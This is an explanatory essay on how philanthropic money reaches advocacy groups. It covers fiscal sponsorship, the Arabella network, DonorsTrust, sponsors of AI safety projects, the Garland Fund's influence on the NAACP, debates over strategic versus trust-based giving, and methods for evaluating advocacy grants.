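The return also groups spending by broad subject rather than by project. For example, it reports $93.2 million for environmental work, which may or may not include the Alaska project. Five project leaders are among the best-paid staff, and one earned more than the fund's president, but the return lists them under titles such as "project director" without naming their projects. If the Alaska project passes some of Hewlett's money to a local group, the New Venture Fund is the grantmaker on record, and it doesn't have to disclose which project chose the recipient.

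Outsiders can also identify some of the New Venture Fund's donors from the donors' own public returns. Grantable's *New Venture Fund*, a database profile, lists 93 grantmakers that gave $395.7 million in 2024 and 2025. Even if all of that arrived in 2024, donors who aren't on the list gave another $233 million that year. Some were probably individuals and companies, which don't file public returns. None of the 93 gave as much as the $123.8 million that came from the fund's largest donor, so that donor is probably missing too, though its return may just not have been in the database yet. The two largest givers on the list, National Philanthropic Trust ($82.1 million) and the Jewish Communal Fund ($46.9 million), mainly pass on other people's money.

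### Four ways to pass money on

*The Models*, a summary of a standard book by Greg Colvin, describes several kinds of fiscal sponsorship, two of which are common. In full sponsorship, or Model A, the project is part of the sponsor, which employs the staff, pays the bills and takes on the legal liability. In a pre-approved grant relationship, or Model C, the project is a separate legal entity. Nonprofit Law Blog's *A Deeper Examination* explains that the sponsor vets the project and signs an agreement with it, donors give to the sponsor, and the sponsor then makes grants to the project.

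Under both models, donations legally belong to the sponsor. According to the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 68-489* (1968), a charity can safely fund bodies that aren't tax-exempt if it keeps control and discretion over how they use the money. A sponsor that merely forwards donations puts its exemption at risk.

A regranting intermediary, such as ClimateWorks, takes money from funders and chooses the recipients itself. With a donor-advised fund, the donor gives money to a charity, which holds it in an account. The donor takes the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later. The charity makes the final decision but usually follows the donor's recommendations.

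| Arrangement | Who does the work | Who usually picks the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Full sponsorship (Model A) | The sponsor's own employees | The original funder, by naming a project |
| Pre-approved grant (Model C) | A separate body | The original funder, from those the sponsor has approved |
| Regranting intermediary | Separate organisations | The intermediary |
| Donor-advised fund | Separate charities | The donor |

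Some organisations combine several of these roles. The New Venture Fund, for example, sponsors projects but also passes money on as grants, which made up $460 million of the $723 million it spent in 2024.

### Why funders and projects use them

A sponsored project can start work quickly. The Sixteen Thirty Fund, quoted in Ballotpedia's *Sixteen Thirty Fund*, says its projects can launch within weeks rather than months or years because they share its lawyers, accountants and payroll. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) notes that an established sponsor also gives a new group credibility with donors. Some projects never need an organisation of their own because their work is temporary. For example, Packard Foundation's *New Venture Fund* includes a two-year grant of $1.75 million for the Census Equity Initiative, and the American census takes place only once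 a decade.

Foundations that want to pool money need an organisation to hold it, as the Proteus Fund did for the marriage collaborative. Ford Foundation's *New Venture Fund* records $2.5 million in October 2025 for the Powering a New Economy Fund, which supports new approaches to community organising. Some donors also value anonymity, which can protect them from harassment or a hostile government but also lets them avoid fair questions about what they are funding.

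### What it costs

Sponsors commonly charge a percentage of a project's income. A less obvious drawback is that projects share one legal entity and therefore one limit on lobbying. If the New Venture Fund had filed the 501(h) election, its 100 or so projects could have spent only $1 million on lobbying between them. It relies instead on the vaguer "substantial part" test. It reported $43.6 million of lobbying in 2024, or 6 per cent of its spending, apparently mostly in grants to other groups.

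Projects also share the consequences of a sponsor's mistakes. The IRS's *Determination Letter 201712014* (2017) revoked the exemption of a charity that sponsored numerous projects. The charity often lacked control over the money and couldn't show that all of it had gone to charitable purposes. Even well-run projects inside such a charity would have to find a new sponsor.

Full sponsorship can also hide how much a project depends on one funder. An independent charity's tax return at least shows its total income and how much of its support comes from the public. A project inside a sponsor files no return of its own, so it can look independent, with its own website, logo and director, while one foundation pays for everything.

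### The Arabella network

Eric Kessler, a former Clinton administration official, founded Arabella Advisors in 2005 as a for-profit firm that advised donors and ran the back offices of non-profits. By 2023 it had 425 employees and was a $60 million business, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Arabella Advisors Dissolves After Years of GOP-Led Investigations* (2025). Its largest non-profit clients were the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a 501(c)(4), and three charities: the New Venture, Hopewell and Windward funds.

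The New Venture Fund had its own seven-member board but close ties to Arabella, which kept its books and had offices at the same address. The fund's president, Lee Bodner, had been a managing director at Arabella. In 2024 the fund paid the firm $21.5 million, about 3 per cent of the fund's spending.

The New Venture Fund's spending fell from $895 million in 2023 to $723 million in 2024. ProPublica's *Sixteen Thirty Fund* lists the fund's 2024 revenue as $282 million and its spending as $311 million. The Chronicle reports that the three charities moved nearly $1.2 billion to nearly 200 projects that year. It also reports that Arabella administered more than $5 billion a year, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The larger number may include money on which Arabella only advised.

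Much of the money moved within the network. Grantable's *Sixteen Thirty Fund* traces $431.8 million in grants to the fund between 2020 and 2025, including $234.8 million from the New Venture Fund. Adding the funds' revenues together counts such transfers twice, so the nearly $1.7 billion that InfluenceWatch's *Arabella Advisors Holdings LLC* gives for the network in 2020 may be too high. The Sixteen Thirty Fund's other donors are especially hard to identify because 501(c)(4) groups no longer have to report donors' names, even to the IRS.

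Conservatives called the network "dark money" and objected that it could present a few rich donors' money as many separate liberal causes. House Republicans held hearings. The attorney general of Washington, D.C., investigated claims that Arabella had broken tax law and in 2024 found them baseless. InfluenceWatch describes the network as controlling a vast collection of activist groups. This is legally correct for fully sponsored projects, because the IRS requires a sponsor to keep control of them, but it doesn't show that anyone at the sponsor tells projects what to campaign for. Legal control belonged to the funds and their boards, and Arabella worked for them as a contractor.

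Cause of Action (2013), a conservative legal group, had proposed that sponsors file their sponsorship agreements with their tax returns. It also wanted limits on how long a project could stay with a sponsor and how much money it could take in. Publishing the agreements would address much of the complaint about hidden projects without exposing individual donors. The limits would do less for transparency and push out large projects that work well under their sponsors.

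Critics on the left care more about who holds power than about which party benefits. In *Gilded Giving 2026*, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026) complain that the biggest donors prefer intermediaries to direct support and are accountable to almost no one. They disclose that their employer, the Institute for Policy Studies, also takes foundation money.

In June 2025 the Gates Foundation stopped making grants through funds that Arabella administered, after giving $450 million through them over 16 years. TheWrap's *Bill Gates Cuts Support of Nonprofit Network Benefiting Democrats* reports that the foundation's internal announcement didn't mention politics and attributed the change to staff increasingly working directly with their partners. That may be the whole reason, but the break also removed a political risk while Republicans were attacking Arabella.

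Gates had given about $28 million a year on average, little compared with the New Venture Fund's $628 million in contributions. But the connection to Arabella had become a liability for projects that relied on Gates, and some non-profits began to distance themselves from the firm.

On 17 November 2025, Sunflower Services (2025) announced that it was buying Arabella's sponsorship services business and that Arabella would close. Sunflower is a public benefit corporation, a company that may earn a profit but must also serve the public. The New Venture Fund was the lead investor, Hopewell and Windward also invested, and about 243 Arabella employees were to move to Sunflower. Bodner said the new company was not a response to Gates's decision. The charities now own the company that runs their back offices, which deals with the objection that a private firm was profiting from them. They still don't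 have to name their donors on their tax returns.

### DonorsTrust

The best-known conservative counterpart is DonorsTrust, a charity founded in 1999 that manages donor-advised funds. DonorsTrust (2025) reported gross receipts of $345.5 million for 2024, which can include proceeds from selling investments as well as gifts. Its donors have much the same privacy as the New Venture Fund's, and outsiders have to trace them the same way, through the donors' own tax returns.

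Grantable's *Donors Trust Inc* lists $67.9 million given to DonorsTrust in 2024 by The 85 Fund, another conservative charity, with only general support stated as the purpose. Vanguard Charitable, which also manages donor-advised funds, gave $5.2 million, so two charities stood between those donors and the final recipient. Givers occasionally reveal more. The Tina Snider Foundation marked $100,000 for the "Gevura Fund of DonorsTrust", presumably the name of an account.

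Some allies of the Republicans who objected to Arabella's secrecy rely on similar rules. CBS News' *Republicans spent years targeting progressive dark money* (2026) reported that Freedom 250, a group linked to President Trump, staged celebrations of the country's 250th birthday with tens of millions of dollars that it doesn't have to disclose.

### Sponsors of AI safety projects

Many AI safety projects are small, new and possibly temporary, so fiscal sponsorship suits them. According to its *FAQs*, Ashgro is a charity that specialises in the field. It uses Model A, which makes the project's leader an Ashgro employee, and typically charges 5 to 10 per cent of the project's income. A typical client might be an independent researcher with a grant or a new five-person group working on AI policy. Such clients need a sponsor to receive money from the foundations and donor-advised funds that give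 only to public charities.

Other sponsors support AI safety alongside other work. Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* lists Modeling Cooperation and Technologies for Pandemic Defense among the teams it has hosted. According to *Announcing SparkWell*, the programme charges 7 per cent and took on AI Safety Brazil for 24 months, alongside projects on farmed fish and lung disease. Rethink Priorities, a research group, also offers sponsorship.

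Pass-through funds add more steps between donor and recipient. The AI Safety Research Fund is a sponsored project set up to make its own grants. A donation to it could go from a donor-advised fund to the project's sponsor and then to a researcher at Ashgro, passing through three charities. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools several donors' money, has made some grants through Manifund, a platform that publishes its grants. Adding the fund's total to Manifund's would count that money twice.

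How much an outsider can learn depends mostly on what each funder chooses to publish. Founders Pledge, for instance, names the recipients of its AI grants, such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that received $100,000. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest funder, publishes only some of its grants. Ashgro's public tax returns give its total income, but a charity's return doesn't have to show how much each project received or from whom. Gifts from individuals and donor-advised funds are the hardest to trace.

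The returns also arrive late. The New Venture Fund's accountant signed its 2024 return in November 2025. On that schedule, money a sponsor receives for an AI project in 2026 would not appear in a return until late 2027. Journalists and legislators who want to know sooner have to ask the project who its sponsor and largest funder are.

### Counting names

Suppose ten groups sign a public letter supporting the nitrate bill. Five are projects of one sponsor, three are independent charities, and the others are the anglers' federation and the nurses' union. The Alder Foundation provides most of the money for the five projects and two of the charities, and another foundation supports the third charity.

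| What an observer counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Names on the letter | 10 |
| Separate legal organisations | 6 |
| Main sources of money | 4 |
| Groups with paying members | 2 |

In 2025 the Packard Foundation supported the Horizons Project, the U.S. Impact Investing Alliance, the Census Equity Initiative, Funders for the Future of Public Data and Protecting Immigrant Families. All five were projects of the New Venture Fund, so they had the same board and at least one funder in common. Most people who saw the five names on a letter would assume they were separate organisations.

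Projects with the same sponsor can still disagree, and a sponsored project may have more local support than an independent charity. But the sponsor's board has final authority over their money and staff, and projects that share a funder can all lose income at once. If Alder stopped funding them, seven of the ten groups on the nitrate letter would lose most of their income.

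## Who should set a movement's strategy, the funder or the grantees

A group that gets most of its income from one foundation has good reason to adopt that foundation's priorities. Historians disagree about whether the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), then the leading American civil rights organisation, adopted the priorities of the Garland Fund, a small left-wing foundation, around 1930. A grant from the fund started the campaign in which the NAACP's lawyers won *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools.

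### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

Charles Garland, a Harvard undergraduate, refused an inheritance of about $1 million because he blamed private property for the world's unrest. Roger Baldwin, who had founded the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to take the money and let a board of radicals give it away. The fund opened in 1922. Garland told its directors not to use conditions, or any other means, to control the groups they supported. One of their first grants gave the NAACP about $3,400 for publicity supporting a federal anti-lynching bill.

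In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), the political scientist Megan Ming Francis argues that the fund later moved the NAACP from fighting racial violence to fighting segregated schools, a shift she calls movement capture. To trace the change, she coded the minutes of the NAACP's monthly board meetings from 1911 to 1940 for labour, education, voting, and lynching and mob violence. Racial violence came up most in every year to 1931, after which mentions of education rose sharply.

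In May 1929 the fund's treasurer, the lawyer Morris Ernst, complained that the directors had no clear purpose and rarely voted for a project with enthusiasm. The board stopped taking applications and decided to consider only projects that its own members or committees sponsored. That October its Committee on Negro Work proposed spending about $300,000 on lawsuits for equal rights in schools, voting, railways and juries. The smallest item in the budget was $10,000 for work against lynching.

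Francis relies most on letters from March 1930, when the committee was cutting the plan to $100,000. Ernst scolded Walter White of the NAACP for being slow with cost estimates. White replied that the NAACP's leaders found Ernst's wishes hazy and he would supply whatever Ernst specified. When he sent the draft, he wrote, "I have no pride of authorship". Francis reads the delay as quiet resistance and the draft as Ernst's programme under White's name. The NAACP was short of money. No donor had given it $1,000 before the fund did, and the proposed grant was the largest anyone had offered it.

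The letters can be read less dramatically. People often disclaim pride of authorship when they want comments on a draft, and White complained mainly that he had already sent the costs. The suits he described to a colleague that month as ready to start included two over voting in primary elections, so lynching was not the only alternative he had in mind. James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP and was the fund's only Black director, was one of the three members of the committee that proposed the 1929 plan. In 1924 he had advised the fund to rank the campaign against lynching first among five priorities and school funding last. Francis thinks Johnson was in no position to insist, which is plausible, but Johnson did put his name to the plan.

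The legal historian John Fabian Witt has been Francis's main critic. *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund* (Dan Ernst, 2020) summarises a published exchange in which he argued that the NAACP's leaders had subtly turned the fund's money to an agenda they already had. Witt gives the evidence in *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* (2022). W.E.B. Du Bois, who edited the NAACP's magazine, applied in 1924 for money to study unequal school funding in the South. The same year, Johnson told the fund that better schools would help Black workers take their place in the labour movement. Both men were appealing to a board that cared most about labour, but they raised the issue of schooling five years before Morris Ernst demanded a new policy.

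Francis answers that Du Bois championed many causes and distrusted white foundations that wanted a role in the work, and that his own magazine was cut from the 1930 grant. These points weaken the claim that he planned the campaign, but his application is still evidence for it.

Witt also says that only 3 per cent of the fund's money went to the lawsuits, though his other figures imply about half that. The percentage matters little to the question of how the grant affected the NAACP, because a sum that is trivial to a funder can be enormous to the group receiving it.

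The fund's directors were divided and their plan had several aims, which fits badly with the view that the fund captured the NAACP for a single purpose. The directors approved the $100,000 by six votes to five, and Baldwin and the Communists voted against it. The plan covered segregated schools, railway cars, juries and housing. Then the stock market crash shrank the fund's assets, and it paid barely $30,000 in all. White protested in 1933 that the fund was abandoning issues the NAACP cared about. In 1934 Charles Hamilton Houston, the NAACP's own lawyer, dropped the transport cases because $10,000 couldn't pay for two national campaigns. The fund had put schools high on the list, but much of the narrowing to schools resulted from a lack of money.

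On this evidence, Francis is right that the initiative passed to the funder in 1929 and 1930, and that racial violence lost its place in the new programme as a result. Her count of board minutes can't show how much of the later change the grant caused, since any board talks more about a project once it has lawyers working on it. She also acknowledges that the NAACP kept pressing Congress for an anti-lynching law, and Witt is right that schools were already among the organisation's aims. In *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)*, Witt (2025) no longer argues over who co-opted whom and instead describes a "mutual remaking", in which labour and Black organisations learned from each other through the fund. That is probably true of many of the people involved, but it doesn't address the fact that only the funder could withhold the money.

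### Did money lead the protest or follow it?

By the 1960s civil rights groups had many more funders, so researchers could compare grants with protest over time. Herbert Haines did this in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), tracking the outside income of the main Black organisations. According to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of lecture slides on social movements, he found that income rose for the movement as a whole, and for its moderates in particular, while other groups were becoming more militant. Haines concluded that militancy had helped the moderates, because riots and talk of Black Power made white donors keener to support organisations they found reasonable.

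Haines called this a positive radical flank effect. A negative one occurs when radicals provoke a backlash that hurts moderates too. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines explains that "radical" and "moderate" depend on how far outsiders accept a group's aims, language and tactics as legitimate. A group can therefore become moderate without changing anything if a more alarming group appears.

The pattern fits Haines's explanation, but it may also reflect other changes in the same years. Moderates had won major laws, foundations were growing richer, and television had shown southern violence to northern donors. The data cover too few organisations and years to separate these causes. A reviewer in Southern Changes also complained that Haines's later book didn't make clear how he had chosen which organisations to include.

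In *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert tested a different claim, that foundations had created or directed the civil rights movement. If they had, grants should have come before protest. Jenkins and Eckert compared foundation grants with newspaper reports of protest from the early 1950s onwards and found that the money mostly came after the protests. It went largely to professional and moderate organisations, not to the groups that had led the sit-ins and marches. They thought this shaped the movement's later form but did not cause its decline, which they attributed mainly to other political changes. Jenkins and Halcli later extended the period to 1990 and concluded that foundation support was "overwhelmingly reactive to indigenous protest activism", as quoted in *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, and the Civil Rights Movement*.

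"Overwhelmingly" leaves room for exceptions, and some of them mattered. The same article notes that in 1953, two years before the Montgomery bus boycott, the Field Foundation began supporting the NAACP and two other foundations began funding the Highlander Center, a training school for organisers in Tennessee. These grants were small beside later ones and would barely show up in a study of totals, but a little money for training before a movement begins may do more than a large grant after the movement has become front-page news.

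### Capture, channelling and selection

Money can change a movement in several ways that call for different remedies, though critics often treat them all as capture. Suppose the Alder Foundation prefers a limit on fertiliser to state-funded water filters, and prefers lobbying to picketing.

| Process | What happens in the Clean Wells Coalition | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The rural parents stop demanding filters and campaign for the limit | The goal changes during talks over a grant, against earlier plans |
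| Channelling | The parents keep their demand but replace pickets with a paid policy director | Tactics and staffing change while the goal stays put |
| Selection | The parents change nothing, and Alder funds a law charity that always wanted the limit | Groups stay the same but their budgets diverge |

Selection is the easiest of these to overlook, because every grantee can truthfully say that nobody told it what to do. It tends to favour moderates, partly because foundations fear that links to radicals would damage their reputations, as Edward Walker notes. The Ford Foundation's grants in the late 1960s look like selection. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Ford preferred established organisations working in education and law, and its largest civil rights grants went to the National Urban League and the NAACP. Jenkins and Eckert's results fit both selection and channelling, since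 funders chose moderates and then helped them grow more professional.

In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Erica Kohl-Arenas says foundations repeatedly encouraged the farm workers' movement to provide services instead of pursuing radical politics. This is closer to channelling, though it becomes capture if the services replace the movement's original demands.

Witt doubts that making one tactic cheaper always shifts a movement towards that tactic. He compares litigation and organising to the flour and butter in a pie crust. If flour gets cheaper, a cook makes more pie with the same recipe. The comparison works when a movement's members agree on the mix of tactics. When they don't, as Witt concedes, subsidies can strengthen one faction against another.

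### Three doctrines

Foundations have long argued among themselves about who should set strategy. The standard case for the funder is *Money Well Spent* (2008), by Paul Brest, then president of the Hewlett Foundation, and Hal Harvey, who was about to run ClimateWorks. In strategic philanthropy, the donor chooses a clear goal, uses evidence to work out how to achieve it, funds organisations that can carry out the plan, and monitors progress. On this view, a donor who skips these steps wastes money that could have helped someone. *Design to Win* was a plan of this kind.

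In *Strategic Philanthropy for a Complex World* (2014), John Kania, Mark Kramer and Patty Russell objected that such plans suit only some problems. All three worked at FSG, a consulting firm that had done much to spread strategic philanthropy. They wrote that known steps lead to a predictable result in simple problems and in complicated ones, such as building a hospital. In complex problems, such as improving the health of a city, many people react to each other and success in one place may not repeat in another. For these they recommended emergent strategy, an idea they took from the management scholar Henry Mintzberg. The funder keeps a broad aim but works out the route with others and changes it as conditions change.

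Under emergent strategy the funder still sets the direction, while trust-based grantmaking leaves that to the grantee. The Trust-Based Philanthropy Project, which several foundations launched in 2020, asks funders to give unrestricted money for several years, do their own research on applicants instead of demanding long proposals, and cut paperwork. Its supporters argue that people close to a problem usually understand it best, and that the standard application process wastes their time and discourages honesty.

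In *Why I Regret Pushing Strategic Philanthropy*, a 2016 article for The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Harvey himself complained that foundation staff had come to treat strategy as their own property. They designed the work in their offices and then burdened grantees with plans and measurements. He advised funders to find outstanding people and give them room to work. He still supported clear goals, and somebody at the foundation would still have to decide which people were outstanding.

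Kramer went further in *Where Strategic Philanthropy Went Wrong* (2024), written with Steve Phillips, a civil rights lawyer and writer on politics. They argued that decades of expert-designed programmes had failed to make much progress on America's social problems. They blamed the assumption that wealthy donors and their advisers know better than the people they want to help, and urged funders to increase those people's economic and political power. HistPhil's *Radical Fund Book Forum* (2026) similarly argues that mainstream foundations rely on expertise and on persuading elites, and that this has achieved little with a federal government openly hostile to them.

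Judging philanthropy by national poverty or health figures is harsh, because governments spend far more than foundations do. The tobacco and marriage campaigns also count against Kramer and Phillips's argument, since both had professional staff, polling and written plans, and both got most of the laws they wanted.

Brest had set out his defence by 2015, in *Strategic Philanthropy and Its Discontents*. He argued that critics were describing strategy done badly. In his view, a competent strategist consults the people affected, expects to be wrong and changes course, so emergent strategy is not a separate doctrine. He also argued that the funder doesn't have to write the plan, and he favoured general support when a grantee's aims match the funder's. This answers Harvey fairly well, whose complaint was about how foundations behaved, but it doesn't answer Kramer and Phillips, who object to the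 donor's right to choose the goal.

Some critics would prefer donors to have no plan. Dudziak (2025), in *What Money Can Do*, hopes today's rich won't use the Garland Fund as a template, and wants more people like Chuck Feeney, who in her account gave everything away "without a master plan". Feeney is an odd model for giving without a plan, because his foundation, Atlantic Philanthropies, made a deliberate big bet on health reform.

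### What happens when a donor lets go

MacKenzie Scott, who became a billionaire through her divorce from Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, has given more than any other donor on these terms. Since 2020 she has made thousands of unrestricted gifts, most of them to organisations that had never applied. The Center for Effective Philanthropy followed recipients for three years and surveyed 277 of them for its first report, in 2022. Scott's median gift was $5 million, compared with about $100,000 for the large foundations the centre usually studies. More than 800 recipients answered the survey for the final report in 2025.

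Foundation staff had worried that organisations would waste such large sums, or expand and then run out of money once the gift was spent. Few recipients reported either problem. Recipients said they had expanded programmes, raised pay and built reserves, and roughly nine in ten said the gift had strengthened their long-term finances.

This is good evidence that established charities can handle a large unrestricted gift, but weaker evidence about impact. The findings depend largely on recipients' own accounts, and recipients are unlikely to admit wasting $5 million. Scott's advisers had also investigated the organisations and picked ones they thought well run. A fair test would follow similar organisations that narrowly missed a gift, or received the same amount with restrictions. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the benefit came from the lack of restrictions rather than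 the money itself. Many recipients also provide services, and a food bank with a reserve can use extra money more easily than a coalition that has to persuade 26 senators.

Scott lets recipients set their own strategy but still chooses the recipients, so her method guards against capture but doesn't address selection. Funders also extend trust unevenly. Newsday reported on a study in which only a third of Black-led non-profits received general operating support, compared with just over half of others, and the Black-led groups had far fewer funders who kept giving. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors Leery of Supporting Grassroots Organizing Need to Rethink How They Evaluate* describes ways round this. The Sandler Foundation never asked for proposals, which spares grantees paperwork but still leaves the foundation to choose them. Participatory grantmaking hands over selection as well,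 by letting community leaders pick the recipients.

### Where the doctrines really part

Much of the quarrel is about manners, since nobody defends pointless reports or plans that can't change. The remaining differences are harder to settle.

Brest's side assumes that a funder can see things a grantee can't. A programme officer who reads 50 groups' reports may notice that the same tactic keeps failing, while each group sees only its own failure and puts it down to bad luck. But groups may report less bad news to a funder than their leaders share with each other. The farmers in Clean Wells know which of their neighbours would accept a fertiliser limit, and Alder is unlikely to learn this from a proposal.

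The Chronicle of Philanthropy recommends putting grantees on a foundation's board, which may bring together both kinds of knowledge. The Garland Fund tried something similar, operating for most of its life without full-time staff and relying on directors who were activists. According to Witt, this kept running costs below 5 per cent of assets but made conflicts of interest almost inevitable, because directors knew most about the causes they belonged to. A growing share of the money went to projects that insiders sponsored. A movement leader on the board can correct a funder's ignorance, but a group with no ally there may fare worse than it would if a disinterested official made the grants.

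A failed strategy also does less harm to the funder than to the grantees. The Garland Fund gave $55,000 to a socialist newspaper that folded within months, and lost nearly $40,000 in bail when labour organisers fled to the Soviet Union. Its directors were embarrassed but kept making grants. When MacArthur's nuclear "Big Bet" failed, the foundation kept its endowment while its grantees lost staff. This is a strong argument for letting grantees refuse a plan without losing their funding, but a weaker one for letting them decide everything, because their leaders can also make mistakes that harm other people. If the law charities in Clean Wells accept a weak nitrate limit, they can announce a victory while the rural parents keep buying bottled water.

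Coordination is the best reason to put someone in charge of strategy, but it need not be the funder. Advocates wrote the strategy in *Winning Marriage*, and the funders aligned their grants with it. The Garland Fund had no common plan for most of its existence. During the Scottsboro case, in which Alabama courts condemned Black teenagers on false charges of rape, it supported two bitter rivals, the NAACP and the Communist-backed International Labor Defense.

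A movement probably needs more direction when one group's failure can bind the rest. Eight groups can try eight approaches to persuading county boards, and a defeat in one county does the others little harm. But a careless lawsuit that reaches the state supreme court can set an unfavorable precedent for all of them. Clean Wells would be wise to agree in advance on who may sue and when, and to let each group run its own county campaign. Alder could pay for the lawyers' meeting without having a vote at it.

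## Measuring whether advocacy grants worked

Whoever sets a movement's strategy needs to know whether it is working. A charity that runs job-training classes can measure their effect by comparing hundreds of people who took a class with hundreds who didn't. The Clean Wells Coalition has one nitrate bill before one legislature, so nobody can observe how the vote would have gone without the coalition.

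### Why advocacy is hard to evaluate

Even a complete record of who persuaded whom may not settle who deserves the credit. Suppose a bill needs 26 votes in the state senate and gets exactly 26, and groups of anglers, nurses and rural parents each won over one of those senators. The bill would have failed if any one of the groups had not won its vote, so each can truthfully claim to have been decisive. If a 27th senator had voted yes for her own reasons, none of the groups would have been decisive, even though they had done the same work.

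Steven Teles, who studied Olin's grants, and Mark Schmitt, a former policy director at the Open Society Institute, describe other obstacles in a much-cited essay (Teles and Schmitt, 2011, *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*). Opponents adapt, so a tactic that won last time may fail next time. Flooding Congress with phone calls once signalled mass support, but it became nearly useless after everyone started doing it. A cause can also make no progress for decades and then succeed suddenly. In a later interview, Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, because advocates need to be ready but chance mostly decides when they succeed. Skocpol drew a lesson about organising from the different fates of health reform and the carbon cap, but Teles and Schmitt thought the main reason for the difference might be dumb luck.

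The people who know most about a campaign tend to depend on the funder asking about it. For example, a director whose grant is up for renewal is unlikely to report that the bill would have passed without the campaign.

### Judging organisations instead of campaigns

Teles and Schmitt conclude that evaluating a single project is almost impossible, and propose that funders evaluate the advocates instead. A funder would ask whether an organisation notices opportunities, changes tactics when they stop working, keeps talented people and has the trust of legislators and other groups. The funder would spread its money across many organisations, expect many failures and judge the whole portfolio over as long a period as it could.

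The long period matters because a law can unravel or come under attack after it passes. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 came apart bit by bit, while airline deregulation lasted. After President Obama signed the Affordable Care Act, the House voted 67 times in a row to repeal it, as Booth notes in *Could Foundations Have Mounted A Better Defense of the Affordable Care Act?*

Professional evaluators objected in replies published by *Stanford Social Innovation Review*. Julia Coffman and Tanya Beer said the essay ignored a decade of work on tools designed for advocacy. Teles and Schmitt answered that one such tool let evaluators pick freely from 43 activities and results, so evaluators were still relying on judgement but admitting it less openly. David Devlin-Foltz of the Aspen Institute made the stronger point that evaluation can help advocates improve even when it can't establish who caused a change.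 In 1990, for example, an evaluation for the Rockefeller Foundation criticised the state-level work of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank, and recommended dropping or rethinking it. The Center hired someone who redesigned the work and won new money from Ford and others, according to Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy Case Study*.

The Walton Family Foundation rejected the argument altogether, although Teles and Schmitt had named it as a funder that already judged organisations the way they recommended. Holley, Carr and King, writing for the foundation in *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, argued that every advocacy grant should start with a written plan linking activities to results, and that independently verifiable data should show whether the grantee achieved them.

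Judging organisations has a further drawback for coalitions, because a programme officer's sense of who is capable and trusted comes from the people she meets, and she is more likely to meet lawyers in the capital than parents in a farming county. Her judgement is also hard to disprove, since she can always say that an organisation that never wins anything is waiting for the right moment. A checklist may help with both problems. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* offers nine conditions for comparing possible investments, including good timing and effective champions, to supplement expert judgement.

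### What the main methods can show

Interim measures track progress before the final vote. The evaluator counts something, such as a bill's sponsors, and counts again later. This is a good way to check whether a grantee did the work, and a bill with no sponsors after three years is probably in trouble. But a rising count is weak evidence that a law is more likely to pass, because passing a minor law can convince politicians that they have dealt with the problem, and early success can rouse opponents.

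Walton's own example shows how weak the link can be. The foundation helped pay for a 2009 report on teacher evaluation, which the education secretary, Arne Duncan, cited in a speech. For a later report by the same group, Walton measured success by press coverage and downloads. Teles calls downloads a vanity metric. Duncan's speech is better evidence, though he may have cited the report only to support a view he already held.

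In contribution analysis, the evaluator writes down the chain of events by which the grant should lead to the law, gathers evidence for each link, looks for other explanations and then decides whether the grant plausibly helped. This can reveal where the chain broke, as ORS Impact found with MacArthur's nuclear programme. The method can't measure how much the grant contributed, and an evaluator who writes the chain after the outcome is known can fit it to whatever happened.

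Comparing places comes closest to an experiment. The evaluator finds states with and without a coalition, matches them on politics and income, and checks whether their laws diverged. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities once claimed that it had created the idea of state earned income tax credits, which top up the incomes of low-paid workers, and run campaigns that got them adopted. Suzanne Kahn checked this claim for Open Philanthropy and found that half of the 30 states that had adopted a credit had no state group affiliated with the Center's efforts beforehand. But when seven states later made their credits refundable, so that people who owed little tax could receive cash, the Center had a partner in six of them.

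Neither figure means much unless we know how many other states had such a group and did nothing. Advocacy also reached states without affiliates. Kahn (2017) found that in the late 1980s the Center and an association of state legislatures played a central role in telling legislators that such credits were an option. Comparisons across places miss this kind of influence because ideas spread between states.

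Interviews with policymakers can uncover evidence that isn't in any public record. A careful interviewer asks a senator what changed her mind before mentioning the coalition. But politicians prefer to say that the facts persuaded them, and many won't talk. When Soskis studied health reform, he had trouble reaching congressional staff, especially current staff, so he couldn't independently verify some of what grantees and foundations told him about their dealings with lawmakers. He also warned in *An Update on Open Philanthropy's History of Philanthropy Project* (2015) that accounts of a victory tend to credit whoever made the final push over those who did the earlier work.

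### Process tracing with numbers

In process tracing, an evaluator studies a single case by listing rival explanations for what happened, working out what evidence each should have left behind, and looking for it. The most useful evidence would be surprising if the explanation it supports were false.

Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Clean Wells was decisive, meaning that the nitrate bill would have failed without it. She then finds a private email in which the committee chair tells his staff that he is dropping his opposition because the anglers filled his town meeting. She estimates that the chance of finding such an email was 40 per cent if the coalition was decisive and 10 per cent if it wasn't, so the email is four times as likely if the coalition was decisive.

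Among 1,000 campaigns like this one, the coalition would be decisive in 300, and 120 of those would produce such an email. Of the other 700, 70 would also produce one. The coalition would therefore be decisive in 120 of the 190 campaigns with an email, or 63 per cent. The email multiplies the odds that the coalition was decisive by four, from 30:70 to 120:70.

Now suppose the evaluator has no email, only the coalition director's report that the chair told her the same thing. The director wants her grant renewed, and politicians flatter visitors, so the evaluator might expect to hear this story 90 per cent of the time if the coalition was decisive and 75 per cent of the time if it wasn't. The report is then only 1.2 times as likely if the coalition was decisive, and the evaluator's belief that it was rises from 30 to just 34 per cent. If the director claimed no such success, that belief should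 fall to about 15 per cent, so a grantee's silence can be more informative than its claims of success.

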